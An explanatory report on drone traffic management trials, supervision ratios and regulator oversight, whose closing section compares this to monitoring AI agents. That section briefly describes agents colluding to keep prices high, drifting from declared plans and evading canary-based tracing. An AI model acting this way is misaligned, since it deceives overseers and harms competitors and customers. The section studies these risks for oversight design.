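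GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that the FAA has identified spoofing and jamming as threats to aviation but has not finished assessing the risks and remedies. Text messages between pilots and controllers are also vulnerable to interception and spoofing, and GAO warns that a false cancellation of a clearance could delay or endanger flights.

The FAA has no system that detects every threat of this kind in real time, so it investigates interference only after someone reports it. Officials blamed tight budgets. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, which include better monitoring.

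The audit focused on systems that serve commercial flights, but it also found that the FAA has no set procedures for sharing threat information with non-federal organisations outside its existing working groups. This matters for drones because most UTM providers are private companies. Unless they belong to one of those groups, they may learn about interference over a city only when their own drones stop operating normally.

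## What trials and daily operations have shown

Most evidence on how drones from different companies interact comes from simulations. Since 2019, several providers have also run their software side by side on real flights, first in two government trials, then in commercial service around Dallas, and in 2026 over an English town.

### NASA's final trial

NASA tested UTM in four demonstrations of increasing difficulty. The last, Technical Capability Level 4 (TCL4), took place in 2019 in urban areas of Nevada and Texas. The teams included service providers, drone operators, public safety agencies, and suppliers of weather, radar and mobile phone services. They flew real drones and added simulated ones to create dense traffic and deliberate conflicts without risking collisions.

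The five scenarios involved a sudden storm, an emergency at a concert, a light aircraft crossing a drone's reserved airspace near an airport, a widespread loss of communications and navigation, and a suburb that filled with drones until one provider's system failed.

Rios, Homola and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic Deconfliction Performance*, measured strategic deconfliction on 327 flights from the 23 runs they judged good enough to analyse, leaving out any flights that went off-nominal. A flight passed if its plan overlapped no other plan, or if both operators had agreed to the overlap and would keep their drones apart by other means. In all, 311 flights (95.1%) passed. The team's criterion was 95%, so one more conflicting pair would have put the result below it, although the report also lists a lower minimum of 90%.

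Agreed overlaps account for much of this success rate. They involved 185 flights, so only about four in ten flights had their reserved airspace to themselves. Some of the agreements meant little, because several providers had programmed fixed answers, which the trial rules allowed. Examples included accepting every request from a simulated drone or refusing every request that concerned a live one. The test ranges' own safety procedures kept the real drones apart whatever the traffic software did, so the trial did not measure how safe an agreed overlap would be.

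The 16 flights that failed were all simulated and formed eight conflicting pairs. In seven pairs, the same provider managed both flights. Rios and colleagues suspect that some providers checked new plans against other providers' plans but not against those of their own customers. NASA had put every provider through joint tests before the trial, and the team concluded that such tests should also cover conflicts between flights managed by the same provider.

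NASA also tested whether ordinary flights could make way for urgent ones. The test included 21 priority flights, counting those with permission to enter closed airspace. When operators announced the priority flights, 64 ordinary flights were in the way, and 15 still were when the priority flights began. About 77% had cleared in time, below the 90% minimum. NASA recorded the result as inconclusive because the test schedule usually left less than the planned five minutes' notice.

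In one of those 15 cases, one operator's mistake forced another to break the rules. A real drone took off on a plan that overlapped a simulated drone's plan without an agreement. The organisers then closed part of the airspace at about two minutes' notice. The real drone entered the closed area with permission, but its operator did not update its plan. The simulated drone was already inside, had no such permission, and could leave only by descending through the blocks that the real drone had declared. Judged by the overlap alone, the simulated drone broke the rules, although it had no legal way out.

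Rios and colleagues blame short notice and limited operator training for such cases. Participants also knew from the script that a priority flight was coming, an advantage they would lack in daily service.

### The FAA's field test

The FAA's UTM Field Test ran from July 2022 to April 2023 and used the ASTM standard, which did not exist at the time of TCL4. Six companies supplied traffic management software: ANRA, AX Enterprize, CAL Analytics, Collins, OneSky and Wing. One team flew in Rome, New York, and completed 197 flights in the final week. The other flew in Virginia and in Corpus Christi, Texas, and completed 147. Some of these flights were simulated. The organisers kept scripting to a minimum so that participants would have to react to events.

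Traffic peaked at 18 drones in 15 square miles (39 square kilometres) in New York, and at six drones in 0.2 square miles (half a square kilometre) at the other team's sites. Operators usually had their plans accepted on the first attempt, which the FAA credits to screens that showed everyone else's plans.

The table shows what happened after take-off or after a plan had to change. The Virginia and Texas figures include some rehearsal flights.

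| Measure | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that went off-nominal unexpectedly | 5 of 105 (5%) | 34 of 255 (13%) |
| Average delay in warning other providers | 1.1 s | 2.1 s |
| Delay in 95% of cases | up to 4.5 s | up to 7.3 s |
| Longest delay | 272 s | 84 s |
| Delay in telling an operator about a conflict with a new airspace restriction, in 95% of cases | up to 6 s | up to 53 s |
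| Average time to replan around a higher-priority flight | 74 s | 162 s |

The 5% of flights that went off-nominal in New York can't be compared directly with the 5% of the time that ASTM's rule allows a drone to be outside its blocks. If every flight strayed for 5% of its duration, the fleet would comply with the rule even though all of its flights would go off-nominal. The FAA nevertheless cites the rule in suggesting that New York's figure may indicate well-sized blocks.

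Across both teams, about one flight in nine strayed unexpectedly from its plan. NASA's formula for when operators can rely on planning alone allowed only one in 1,000 in its middle case, even on the looser reading. Many of the trial's excursions were probably too brief to count under that formula, but if only one in 50 lasted long enough, the rate would still be about one flight in 460. Operators of dense traffic would need live monitoring unless they became much better at keeping to their plans.

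The standard requires a provider to warn others within five seconds in 95% of cases. The New York team met this requirement, but the other team did not. In 7.3 seconds, the drones in the earlier head-on example would get 292 metres closer to each other. The longest delay was 272 seconds, most of the length of a five-minute delivery. The FAA thinks network delays or faults in data collection may explain the extreme values.

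Replanning was slow partly because people did it by hand. Some software also could not change a plan in flight, so the operator had to land first. The FAA warns against treating the times as typical, and the Virginia and Texas average comes from only seven replans.

Providers also recorded the airspace differently. The organisers issued 86 advisory restrictions in New York. Three providers recorded between 23 and 44 of them, which is reasonable if the rest were outside the areas they served, but the fourth recorded 111, more than were issued. When a drone strayed, some providers marked the danger with circles and others with rectangles, because the standard does not specify a method. The standard also does not specify what should happen when a high-priority flight meets a lower-priority drone that has already strayed.

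The trial left several functions untested. Providers had not finished building the service that checks the 95% rule over many flights, or the arrangement for marking a failed provider as down. The automated tests for admitting providers to the trial covered only some of the standard's requirements. The FAA concluded that the standard should support deconfliction and monitoring among several providers, but that the services still needed evaluation in real operations.

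### Sharing the sky around Dallas

On 30 July 2024 the FAA (2024) authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver packages in the same airspace around Dallas, with UTM keeping their drones apart. The agency called this a first for US aviation. The drones had to stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft, and the FAA expected flights to begin in August.

Routine sharing between delivery companies took longer. In May 2025 Wing and Flytrex, a food delivery company, announced that they had begun coordinating their daily flights automatically. Their announcement, Business Wire's *Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace*, described this as the first time two commercial delivery services in the United States had done so. Around the same time, ten applicants wanted to provide compatible services in Texas, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace World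 2025* (2025). By January 2026 the FAA's evaluation included 17 providers and operators.

Flytrex published the main safety figures in a June 2026 press release, reproduced in sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). In January and February, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie, two suburbs of Dallas. Both flew on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. Flytrex reported that the system had deconflicted every operational intent, with "zero airspace conflicts". *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) attributes the figures to Flytrex, which has an interest in the result.

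Traffic was light, so most drones probably had few others nearby to hit. The 8,000 flights over 31 days averaged about 258 a day. If they were spread evenly over ten hours and two zones, each zone had about 13 flights an hour. At five minutes a flight, about one drone was in the air over each zone at any moment. Busy periods had more, particularly in February, when daily traffic was about three times January's. The two operators were closer together in Wylie, where a Wing site was 1.36 miles (2.2 kilometres) from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

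### What counts as a conflict

A "conflict" can be a predicted close approach, as in the avoidance studies, or an overlap between two plans, as in the ASTM standard. In TCL4, an overlap counted as a conflict only if the operators had not agreed to it.

Flytrex did not define "conflict", but it attached the figure of zero to operational intents, so it probably meant that no two accepted plans overlapped, which is what the software is designed to prevent. A count of zero conflicts in this sense does not show how close the drones came in flight or how often they left their blocks. Two drones could pass within a few metres of each other after one had strayed, and the count would still be zero.

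The claimed 100% deconfliction rate does not show how many plans conflicted to begin with. It would have been the same if none of the 8,000 original plans had overlapped. The number of plans that providers delayed, moved or refused would better indicate how many conflicts the system resolved.

The result is still an improvement on TCL4, where about one flight in 20 had an unresolved conflict. At that rate the Dallas companies would have had about 390 such flights. The comparison is not quite fair because NASA deliberately made its scenarios crowded, but a provider that failed to check its own customers' plans against one another would probably have produced at least one overlap over 8,000 flights.

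### What zero events in 8,000 flights can establish

A run of flights without an accident limits how high the accident rate can be, but does not show that it is zero. Suppose each flight has the same chance, p, of an event, and that flights are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

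e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 3.0 and p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 8,000 flights the bound is 3/8,000, or about one in 2,700 per flight.

This is a respectable limit for overlapping plans, but a very weak one for collisions. If the two companies also had no mid-air collisions, as their announcement implies, the record would still be compatible with a rate of one collision in 2,700 flights. At the current US total of about 5,000 flights a day, that would mean nearly two collisions every day. The true rate is surely far lower, but the evidence for that is the design of the system and the simulations in which planning removed about 99% of collisions, rather than the 8,000 flights.

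Safety targets usually apply to flight hours. The NASA team that derived the limits on off-nominal flights used a target of one collision in 10 million flight hours. If 8,000 flights last five minutes each, they total 667 hours, so the bound on the collision rate is one in about 220 hours, or 45,000 times the target.

Confirming the target would take 30 million flight hours without a collision, or 360 million five-minute flights. The same team considered a much looser target of 1.5 injuries on the ground per 100,000 flight hours. If each accident injured one person, about 2.4 million flights without an injury would confirm that. The next table shows how long confirming each target would take at different levels of traffic. The Arizona figure is the maximum in a Zipline proposal, according to DRONELIFE's *UTM*, a news page on drone traffic management.

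| Traffic | Flights per day | Time to confirm the collision target | Time to confirm the looser injury target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Elm and Wylie, early 2026 | 258 | about 3,800 years | about 25 years |
| United States, mid-2026 | 5,000 | about 200 years | about 16 months |
| Zipline's proposal for Arizona | 130,000 | about 7.6 years | about 18 days |
| Uber and Zipline's goal for 2029 | 1 million | about 1 year | 2 to 3 days |

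A single collision would not prove that the target had been missed, but it would raise the flight time required from 30 million hours to about 47 million.

The table's waiting times are optimistic because they are calculated as if every flight hour were equally good evidence. Close approaches increase faster than traffic, so a hundred years of flights over a quiet suburb would not establish the risk over a busy one. If companies add traffic until the waiting times become practical, they will reach high densities before confirming that those densities are safe.

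Regulators can learn faster by counting events that are more common than collisions. NASA's formula allows one off-nominal flight in 430 in sparse traffic of ten flights an hour. By the rule of three, about 1,300 flights with none off-nominal would show with 95% confidence that the rate is within that limit. Companies in Dallas flew six times as many in two months, so they probably already have the data to test it. If they published how often drones left their blocks of airspace, how long they stayed outside and how close they came to other drones, regulators would learn far more than from another month with zero conflicts.

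### The trial at Chorley

sUAS News' *UK CAA Awards Airspace Modernisation Support Fund* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the UK's Civil Aviation Authority funded a group led by ANRA Technologies, with Wing, the delivery company Manna and Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service. The group's trial tested whether the Dallas arrangement would work in Britain and with an emergency service, and whether US lessons about governance and compatible software would carry over.

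ANRA Technologies' *Stakeholder Engagement for SUA for a TRIAL of UTM Services* (2025) describes a plan to fly delivery and fire service drones beyond visual line of sight around Chorley, a town in north-west England, in a reserved area of 4 by 2.5 nautical miles (7.4 by 4.6 kilometres). Flights would begin on 9 March 2026 and continue for at least six months, between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. every day.

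The start was nearly three months late. UK Drone Map's *EGD391* (2026) reproduces the official notice, which made the area a temporary danger area from 29 May to 29 November 2026 and lowered its ceiling from 1,000 to 800 feet above sea level. In November, DRONELIFE reported that the partners had shown that delivery and emergency drones using different traffic management systems could coordinate flights in the same airspace.

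The Chorley trial is useful evidence of compatibility because it paired a fire service with a delivery company, which have different priorities and procedures, whereas Dallas had paired two delivery companies. But UTM at Chorley separated drones only from other drones. The danger area warned crewed aircraft away, and emergency aircraft could telephone for immediate access. The trial therefore did not test what happens when a helicopter appears without an operational intent, the encounter that divides the industry in the United States.

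The trial's timing also limits its influence on British policy, because the CAA stopped taking comments on its UTM concept in August, three months before the danger area was due to expire. The trial can still inform how the CAA approves providers.

### Failures these flights could not reveal

Some failures appear only in heavy traffic. In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulation, replanning became slow when 40 plans arrived within 30 seconds. In Little Elm and Wylie, a flight left each zone about once every five minutes on average, so a sudden storm would have forced only one or two drones to replan, and providers would hardly ever have had to restart their checks. Chain reactions, in which one avoidance manoeuvre causes another, also happen only when several drones are close together. The field test came nearest to this, with six drones in half a square kilometre, but only for short periods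 and under supervision.

Companies also have little reason to compete for airspace unless it is scarce. With one drone in the air at a time, an operator gains almost nothing by booking early or reserving an oversized block, so any allocation rule will look fair in a trial with light traffic. The companies wanted the trials to succeed and knew the regulator was watching, so their behaviour then is a poor guide to how they would treat a rival when a corridor is full at lunchtime.

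The published figures cover only flights that took part in the system. This matters because in the simulations the benefit of planning shrank quickly as flights dropped out. Flytrex's count of operational intents leaves out hobby drones that never filed one, so the number of conflicts recorded in Wylie would have been zero even if such a drone had flown through every afternoon.

A fault shared by a whole fleet is also hard to detect. The rule of three assumes that flights are independent, but one company's flights on the same day are not, so it is better to count days than flights. Thirty-one days without a fleet-wide failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only faults that happen on more than about one day in ten. The two Amazon drones that hit the same crane in Arizona did so on a single morning, and a company could easily fly for two months without having such a day.

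Doubling the length of a failure-free trial only halves the failure rate that remains plausible. If drones at Chorley had flown on all 184 days that the danger area was in place without a shared failure, such a failure could still happen about once every two months. Flights in Texas in January and February also provide little evidence about summer heat or thunderstorms. For faults in the software itself, the count of failure-free days restarts with every update.

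## How people supervise many drones at once

Every flight in these trials and services had a person responsible for it, but that person seldom steered the drone. In Wing's system, software assigns each order to a drone, flies the route, makes the delivery and brings the drone back. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a study by Oregon State University and Wing, reports that the pilot in command can essentially only pause the system, which stops further departures, or order drones to land immediately, which happens very rarely.

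The rest of the pilot's job is to watch for exceptions, such as a helicopter heading for the delivery area or a change in the weather. Other people at the company choose where to fly, get the FAA's approval, keep the records and take responsibility for whatever goes wrong.

### From one drone per pilot to a hundred

Under the ordinary US rules for small drones, a pilot flies one drone at a time and keeps it in sight. A large delivery business cannot work that way. A million five-minute deliveries spread over a ten-hour day would keep about 8,300 drones in the air at once, which would require about 8,300 pilots on duty. With 30 drones per pilot, the business would need about 280 pilots, and with 100 it would need about 83.

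The FAA has raised the ratio of drones to supervisors case by case. The table draws on the FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) to Hylio, which makes farm drones; a company announcement in Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*; and the FAA's late-2025 waivers for Wing and Zipline.

| Company | Drones per pilot | Use and main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hylio | 3 | Farm drones weighing over 55 pounds (25 kilograms), with no visual observer |
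| Sunflower Labs | 6 | Security patrols |
| Zipline | 10 | No paid deliveries, visual observers, access restricted to participants |
| Wing | 100 | No paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight, visual observers |

Wing's figure of 100 drones per pilot does not apply to commercial deliveries, which need other approvals. Wing must also post enough observers to watch the airspace within two miles (3.2 kilometres) of each drone and warn the pilot about other aircraft. Every drone needs an independent system that can bring it down safely if its control link fails, and one drone's failure must not endanger the others.

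### Staff roles in the Part 108 proposal

The proposed Part 108 rule, still under review, would not require a certified pilot. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that pilot certification is "not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation". The agency expects most flights to be autonomous, with very little involvement from the person supervising them.

Responsibility would move from the pilot to the company. Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be the "final authority" on the safety and security of its flights, according to Pilot Institute, a training company. Supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise. The law firm Hogan Lovells says some operators would also need flight coordinators to monitor particular flights and intervene in them. According to a guide from SkyTrade, a coordinator would be mandatory only if the drone manufacturer's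 instructions require one. Manufacturers would therefore have a lot of influence over staffing, and an incentive to require fewer staff because that makes a drone easier to sell.

The proposal instead limits the number of drones per company. According to DroneLife (2025), a company with a permit, the simpler approval for lower-risk flights, could fly up to 100 delivery drones at once, or 25 drones for farming or surveying. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight and requires a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. The permit limits do not cap how many drones one person may watch, so a single coordinator could be in charge of all 100.

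### Experiments with one person and many drones

Researchers use m:N to describe an arrangement in which m people share responsibility for N drones. The usual theory is that performance falls as N rises. Adams and colleagues trace this theory to work in the early 2010s on ground robots, which were less autonomous than today's delivery drones.

A team at NASA's Langley Research Center flew five drones at once with one supervisor per drone, then ran simulations in which each supervisor watched several. Aerospace America reports that the operators consistently said they could not monitor several aircraft at once. They wanted automation to handle the routine parts of a mission so that they could deal with emergencies. NASA's Ames Research Center has built a display for people responsible for 100 small drones. *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* describes a central map beside a list of drones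 and a list of events and alerts, so a supervisor can start from the alerts instead of checking each drone in turn.

Adams and colleagues tested six Wing pilots on the company's simulator. Each pilot sat at two monitors that showed Wing's drones, crewed aircraft, the weather and a chat channel. The simulation covered an area of 37 by 20 miles (60 by 32 kilometres) around Dallas. In the first one-hour session, each pilot supervised about 30 drones in the air. In the second, the average was 76 and the peak was 96. During each session one crewed aircraft approached, then two more, and finally the weather turned bad enough that the pilot was supposed to pause operations.

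The team estimated workload on a scale of 0 to 100 from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity, with 60 as the threshold for overload. The average was about 29 with either fleet size. A computer model had predicted 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger one. Even that model assumed that workload grows slowly:

w = a × (1 + 0.5 ln n)

Here a is the workload from one drone and n is the number of drones. Increasing n from 30 to 90 raises w by only 20%, and the experiment found no meaningful rise.

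The experiment supports the claim that watching 90 healthy drones takes little more effort than watching 30. The team's broader conclusion, that its results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance, is too strong. Every pilot supervised the smaller fleet first, so practice may have hidden a drop in performance with the larger one. The team also designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that no pause was necessary, and left out the command to land. The pilots therefore had more drones to watch but hardly any more decisions to make.

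### Where performance broke down

The pilots made their main mistakes when the weather changed. In the first session, the reported wind rose from 12 to 22 knots (6 to 11 metres per second). About two minutes later, four of the six pilots wrongly answered a question about the system's status, and three were still wrong more than five minutes after the change. Adams and colleagues attribute these errors mostly to pilots not noticing the new report or not acting on it.

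If 30 drones are in the air and each flight lasts five minutes, six take off every minute. Pausing launches five minutes late therefore puts about 30 more drones into the wind.

About 49% of the Wing pilots' recorded glances went to the map of crewed aircraft and only 3% to the weather. The team could not alter the live weather tools, so it showed the weather report as a line of coded text, which may have made the change easier to miss than in real operations. However, the pilots of the Melbourne light show also missed a live wind display. Most of Wing's pilots did better in the second session, after they had learned to check.

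### Why the average workload misleads

Suppose the software needs human help once per 100 flight hours, and each of these exceptions takes three minutes to resolve. Thirty drones in the air accumulate 30 flight hours every hour, so their supervisor would handle an exception about every 3 hours and 20 minutes. This would take 1.5% of the supervisor's time. With 100 drones, exceptions would still take only 5%.

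Suppose the same 30 drones fly for 100 hours without any exceptions, and then a thunderstorm diverts all of them at once. That makes 30 exceptions in 3,000 flight hours, the same rate and the same average workload of 1.5%. But if each drone has 15 minutes of battery left, the supervisor can help only five of them in time, and the other 25 would get no help in time. Helping all 30 would take six people, and helping 100 drones would take 20.

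The staffing claim in Sunflower Labs' announcement relies on an average of this kind. Each of its security drones can fly up to eight hours a day, so the company calculates that one pilot with six drones in the air can support at least 18 installed systems. This calculation holds if the flights are spread evenly around the clock. If each drone flew eight hours a day at random times, more than six would need to be in the air at once about 39% of the time. The company can schedule routine patrols to avoid this, but a storm or power cut could set off alarms at many sites at the same time.

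Zipline's FAA waiver requires all flights to stop as soon as they safely can if GPS positions are lost or degraded, a problem that could affect many drones at once. With ten drones over a closed area, that means one decision and ten landings. Over a city, somebody would also have to know that each drone had a clear place to land.

A single command can resolve many exceptions at once, but only if it suits every drone. Pausing departures usually does, because a drone on the ground is safe. The pause doesn't help drones already in the air, and sending all of those the same command can make matters worse, which is partly why the Orlando pilot let the light show continue. Deliveries can also queue during a pause, and if they all start together when operations resume, they could produce the kind of burst of flight plans that slowed the simulated providers.

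### Sharing drones among several people

Five supervisors with 30 drones each can help one another. If a storm diverts one supervisor's drones, each of the five can take six, and the team settles every exception within 18 minutes instead of 90. If the storm diverts all 150 drones, nobody is free to help, and settling every exception again takes 90 minutes. A team therefore gains most when its members' drones are in different weather. Wing's waiver makes this possible by letting a pilot work from anywhere in the continental United States, but Zipline's pilot has to be inside the operating area.

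Urban Air Mobility News reports that mechanical failures, dense traffic and handovers at take-off or landing can all overload an operator, who then has to pass on tasks or aircraft. Whether the operator does so in time may also depend on trust and self-confidence. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* describes a simulated delivery task with ten experienced drone operators, designed to study how these two factors affect such decisions.

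A working group on multi-aircraft operations, run under a NASA contract, concluded at its July 2025 meeting at Langley that communication affects workload more than the number of drones does (DroneLife, 2026). Its members are now building simulation tools to check the safety of m:N operations, in which m people supervise N drones, before the FAA certifies them (DroneLife, 2026). Attendees also discussed a proposed ASTM standard based on how people and autonomous systems work together, instead of fixed levels of autonomy (Commercial UAV News).

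The finding about communication is another reason to be cautious about the Wing experiment, because its pilots did not have to talk to launch-site staff as they normally would. During a storm or an outage, a supervisor would have to talk to those staff, to colleagues and perhaps to air traffic control at the same time as the exceptions were coming in.

### Who watches the whole sky

The Wing experiment had displays for the company's own drones and for crewed aircraft, but none for rivals' drones. Those drones would not normally appear on the map of crewed aircraft either, because the waivers for Wing and Zipline forbid their drones to transmit the signal that such maps use. Before providers' software kept the fleets apart, operators sometimes called or texted each other about nearby flights, according to Zipline, as reported by The Robot Report.

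A problem shared by several companies can look minor to each of them. Suppose radio interference affects three drones from each of four companies, each with 25 in the air. Each supervisor sees three faults among 25 drones and may suspect the drones themselves. Anyone who could see all four fleets would notice 12 faults in one neighbourhood within the same minute, which points to a shared cause.

Researchers at the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station, working on a project for the FAA, argue that dense operations need a common picture of the airspace. Remote ID alone cannot provide this picture because it reveals only drones that broadcast properly and becomes unreliable beyond a few hundred feet. The researchers built a system of ground sensors, mostly video cameras, that tracks objects and uses their motion to tell drones from birds. They estimate that such systems may have to follow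 25 to 50 objects or more at once and often detect a new one within 0.5 to 5 seconds. They tested their system in two three-day campaigns in Alaska and consider it useful for dense traffic. Those flights followed simple patterns over test sites, so a city with tall buildings would be a much harder test.

### What the regulator can check and stop

In FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford describes the aim for the drone industry as setting a common standard, making sure aircraft comply and then "surveilling that". The FAA has four main tools for this, and most work better after an event than during one.

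- **Flight data.** The FAA can query providers about individual flights. This helps identify a drone that somebody has already noticed, but it is not a live view of all traffic.
- **Records and incident reports.** Wing has to keep lists of its pilots and drones, training records and maintenance logs, and show them to the FAA on request. Reports of mechanical faults matter because two companies may use the same faulty part without knowing it, and the regulator receives reports from both. In December 2025 Zipline asked to be excused from two kinds of fault report, according to PolicyRisk's *Drones Dodge Rules* (2025).
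- **Audits of providers.** The proposed Part 146 would put providers under FAA regulation, as PolicyRisk's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight* explains. Checking providers one at a time could still miss problems that arise between them, such as the repeated checks when many plans arrive together.
- **Suspension.** The FAA can cancel either company's waiver at any time, and can cancel or delay any flights under it if people or property are in danger.

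Suspending a provider is slow compared with a drone flight. In the FAA's field test, news of an airspace restriction sometimes took nearly a minute to reach an operator. A suspension order would also have to keep monitoring in place for the provider's drones already in the air.

### How much supervision to automate

The weather test is the best evidence for automated supervision. Software can compare a wind reading with a limit within a second, whereas half of the pilots had evidently still not paused operations more than five minutes after the weather changed. People are poorly suited to watching for rare events, and Wing's pilots rated their workload so low that the team classed them as underloaded. Software can also respond to 30 diverted drones at once, which no single supervisor can do.

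However, an automated supervisor may share the faults of the drones it supervises. If it uses the same wrong wind reading, map or site coordinates, it will approve the same mistake across the fleet. Drone U's *Part 108*, a training company's comments on the proposed rule, asks the FAA to let pilots or supervisors take manual control in degraded conditions. That would protect against some software faults, but the person would need enough time to take over and enough practice to do it well. In the example above, a supervisor would handle only two or three exceptions in an eight-hour shift and might never have dealt with a storm that diverts every drone.

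The right balance between automation and human control probably differs between commands. Software should be able to pause departures on its own when the wind passes a limit, GPS fails or a drone disappears without explanation. Where possible, it should use a data source that the drones do not depend on. A false alarm delays some deliveries, but if a pause comes five minutes late, 30 more drones can take off into the wind. A person should decide when to resume, because that requires knowing whether the cause has gone. Commands to drones already in the air need more caution, since the safe choice depends on where each drone is and what the others are doing.

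## What drone traffic shows about supervising many AI agents

Companies face a similar supervision problem with AI agents, programs that use large language models to plan and carry out tasks such as booking travel, writing code or buying goods. Agents from different companies can act on the same files, accounts and markets, and no single company controls them all.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, compares shared rules for agents with those for air traffic. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a common framework. The report sorts groups of agents by how much governance they share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as Amazon controlled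 both drones at Tolleson. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as the delivery companies around Dallas do. In open environments, agents meet unfamiliar agents with no common authority, much as a drone may meet a helicopter that has filed no operational intent.

Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents, though agents working for different people could interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Much of the evidence on large groups of agents therefore comes from simulations, as it does for dense drone traffic.

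### Failures between agents

The standard survey of these risks is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It describes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for them. Collusion happens when agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

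Hammond and colleagues tested two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on the American convention of moving right and the other on the Indian convention of moving left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the untrained models. The team deliberately chose opposite conventions, so the 77.5% failure rate is not a forecast for real deployments. But each model followed the convention it had learned, and the failure appeared only when the two met. The drone fleets that trained separately over Frisco had a milder version of this problem.

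More capable agents may coordinate better, because they can communicate and predict each other's actions. Hammond and colleagues don't expect greater capability to reduce conflict and collusion, and it could make both worse. Agents that serve their owners perfectly can still end up in conflict if the owners' interests diverge. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on groups of agents inside companies, cites a study of fifteen risks that emerge from interaction, including conformity and deference to authority. The study found that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent these risks.

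Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of specialised agents rather than in one system. They propose confining such groups to controlled markets with audits, reputation records and human oversight.

### Infrastructure around the agents

Most safety research tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow instructions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to driver training, which makes roads safer but does not replace traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They call the equivalent for AI agents "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems, external to the agents, that identify them, shape their interactions and respond to harm.

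UTM is infrastructure in this sense because it coordinates drones without changing how each one flies. The table matches UTM's main features to their closest counterparts for agents.

| Feature | In drone traffic | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Registered identity | A drone linked to an operator who answers for it | An ID for each running agent, linked to a person or company |
| Declared intent | Timed blocks of airspace | A list of the steps, tools and data the agent will use |
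| Shared record | An index that points to every provider's plans | A directory or log that several companies can check |
| Monitoring | Comparing positions with the declared blocks | Comparing actions with the plan or the agent's permissions |
| Fallback | Landing, flying home or marking temporary blocks | Pausing the agent or undoing its actions |
| Outside rules | Aviation law and ASTM standards | Technical standards, and possibly a regulator |

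### Identity

Chan and colleagues compare an agent ID to an aircraft's tail number. Each running copy of an agent would need its own ID, because two copies of one program can serve different users and behave differently. A separate step, identity binding, would link the copy to a person or company. An intermediary could keep this link private and release it only for a purpose such as legal action, which would reduce the danger to whistleblowers and others who need anonymity.

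Parts of this exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists commercial services, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, that manage the identities and access rights of a company's agents. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment system in Australia that lets the merchant and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

No system tracks an AI agent across all the services it uses. A login token from one service does not identify the agent on another, or link it to other agents it has started. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covers the whole chain of delegation between agents, and that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for future protocols in which each handover would specify the authority and responsibility that pass to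 the new agent.

Another approach needs no register. In the method from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), an investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will process it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. Detection was almost perfect when nobody tried to evade it, and a subtler version still worked when people did. The method requires a supplier with records to search, so an agent running entirely on its owner's computer could escape detection. Remote ID has a similar gap because it reveals only drones that broadcast.

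### Declared plans and commitments

In several recent designs, agents declare what they will do. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a plan lists steps, checkpoints and what to do after a failure. Each plan has a version number and does not authorise anything by itself. The system separately records what the agent does, so that a reviewer can compare the record with the plan. Providers handle operational intents in a similar way, but AOS is still a proposed architecture.

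Checking whether an agent is following a plan written in words is much harder than checking whether a drone is inside its block of airspace. The drone's position is enough to tell, whatever the purpose of the flight. An agent that has declared "data analysis" might do almost anything with the data. *AgenticOS* (2026), which would require agents to submit a manifest of their intentions, calls a mismatch between declared and actual behaviour "intent drift". It concedes that no advance check can rule this out, because no general method can predict what arbitrary code will do. It therefore proposes limiting what agents can express, rejecting unrecognised calls and requiring approval for actions with outside effects.

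Agents also depart from honest plans. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tested how well programming agents follow a given plan for repairing software. Compliance varied between agents, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved results. Following the plan helped every agent resolve more problems, so operators have a practical reason to want compliance as well as a safety reason. But an agent sometimes has to change course after reading an error message, so a useful monitor would have to tell sensible changes from dangerous ones.

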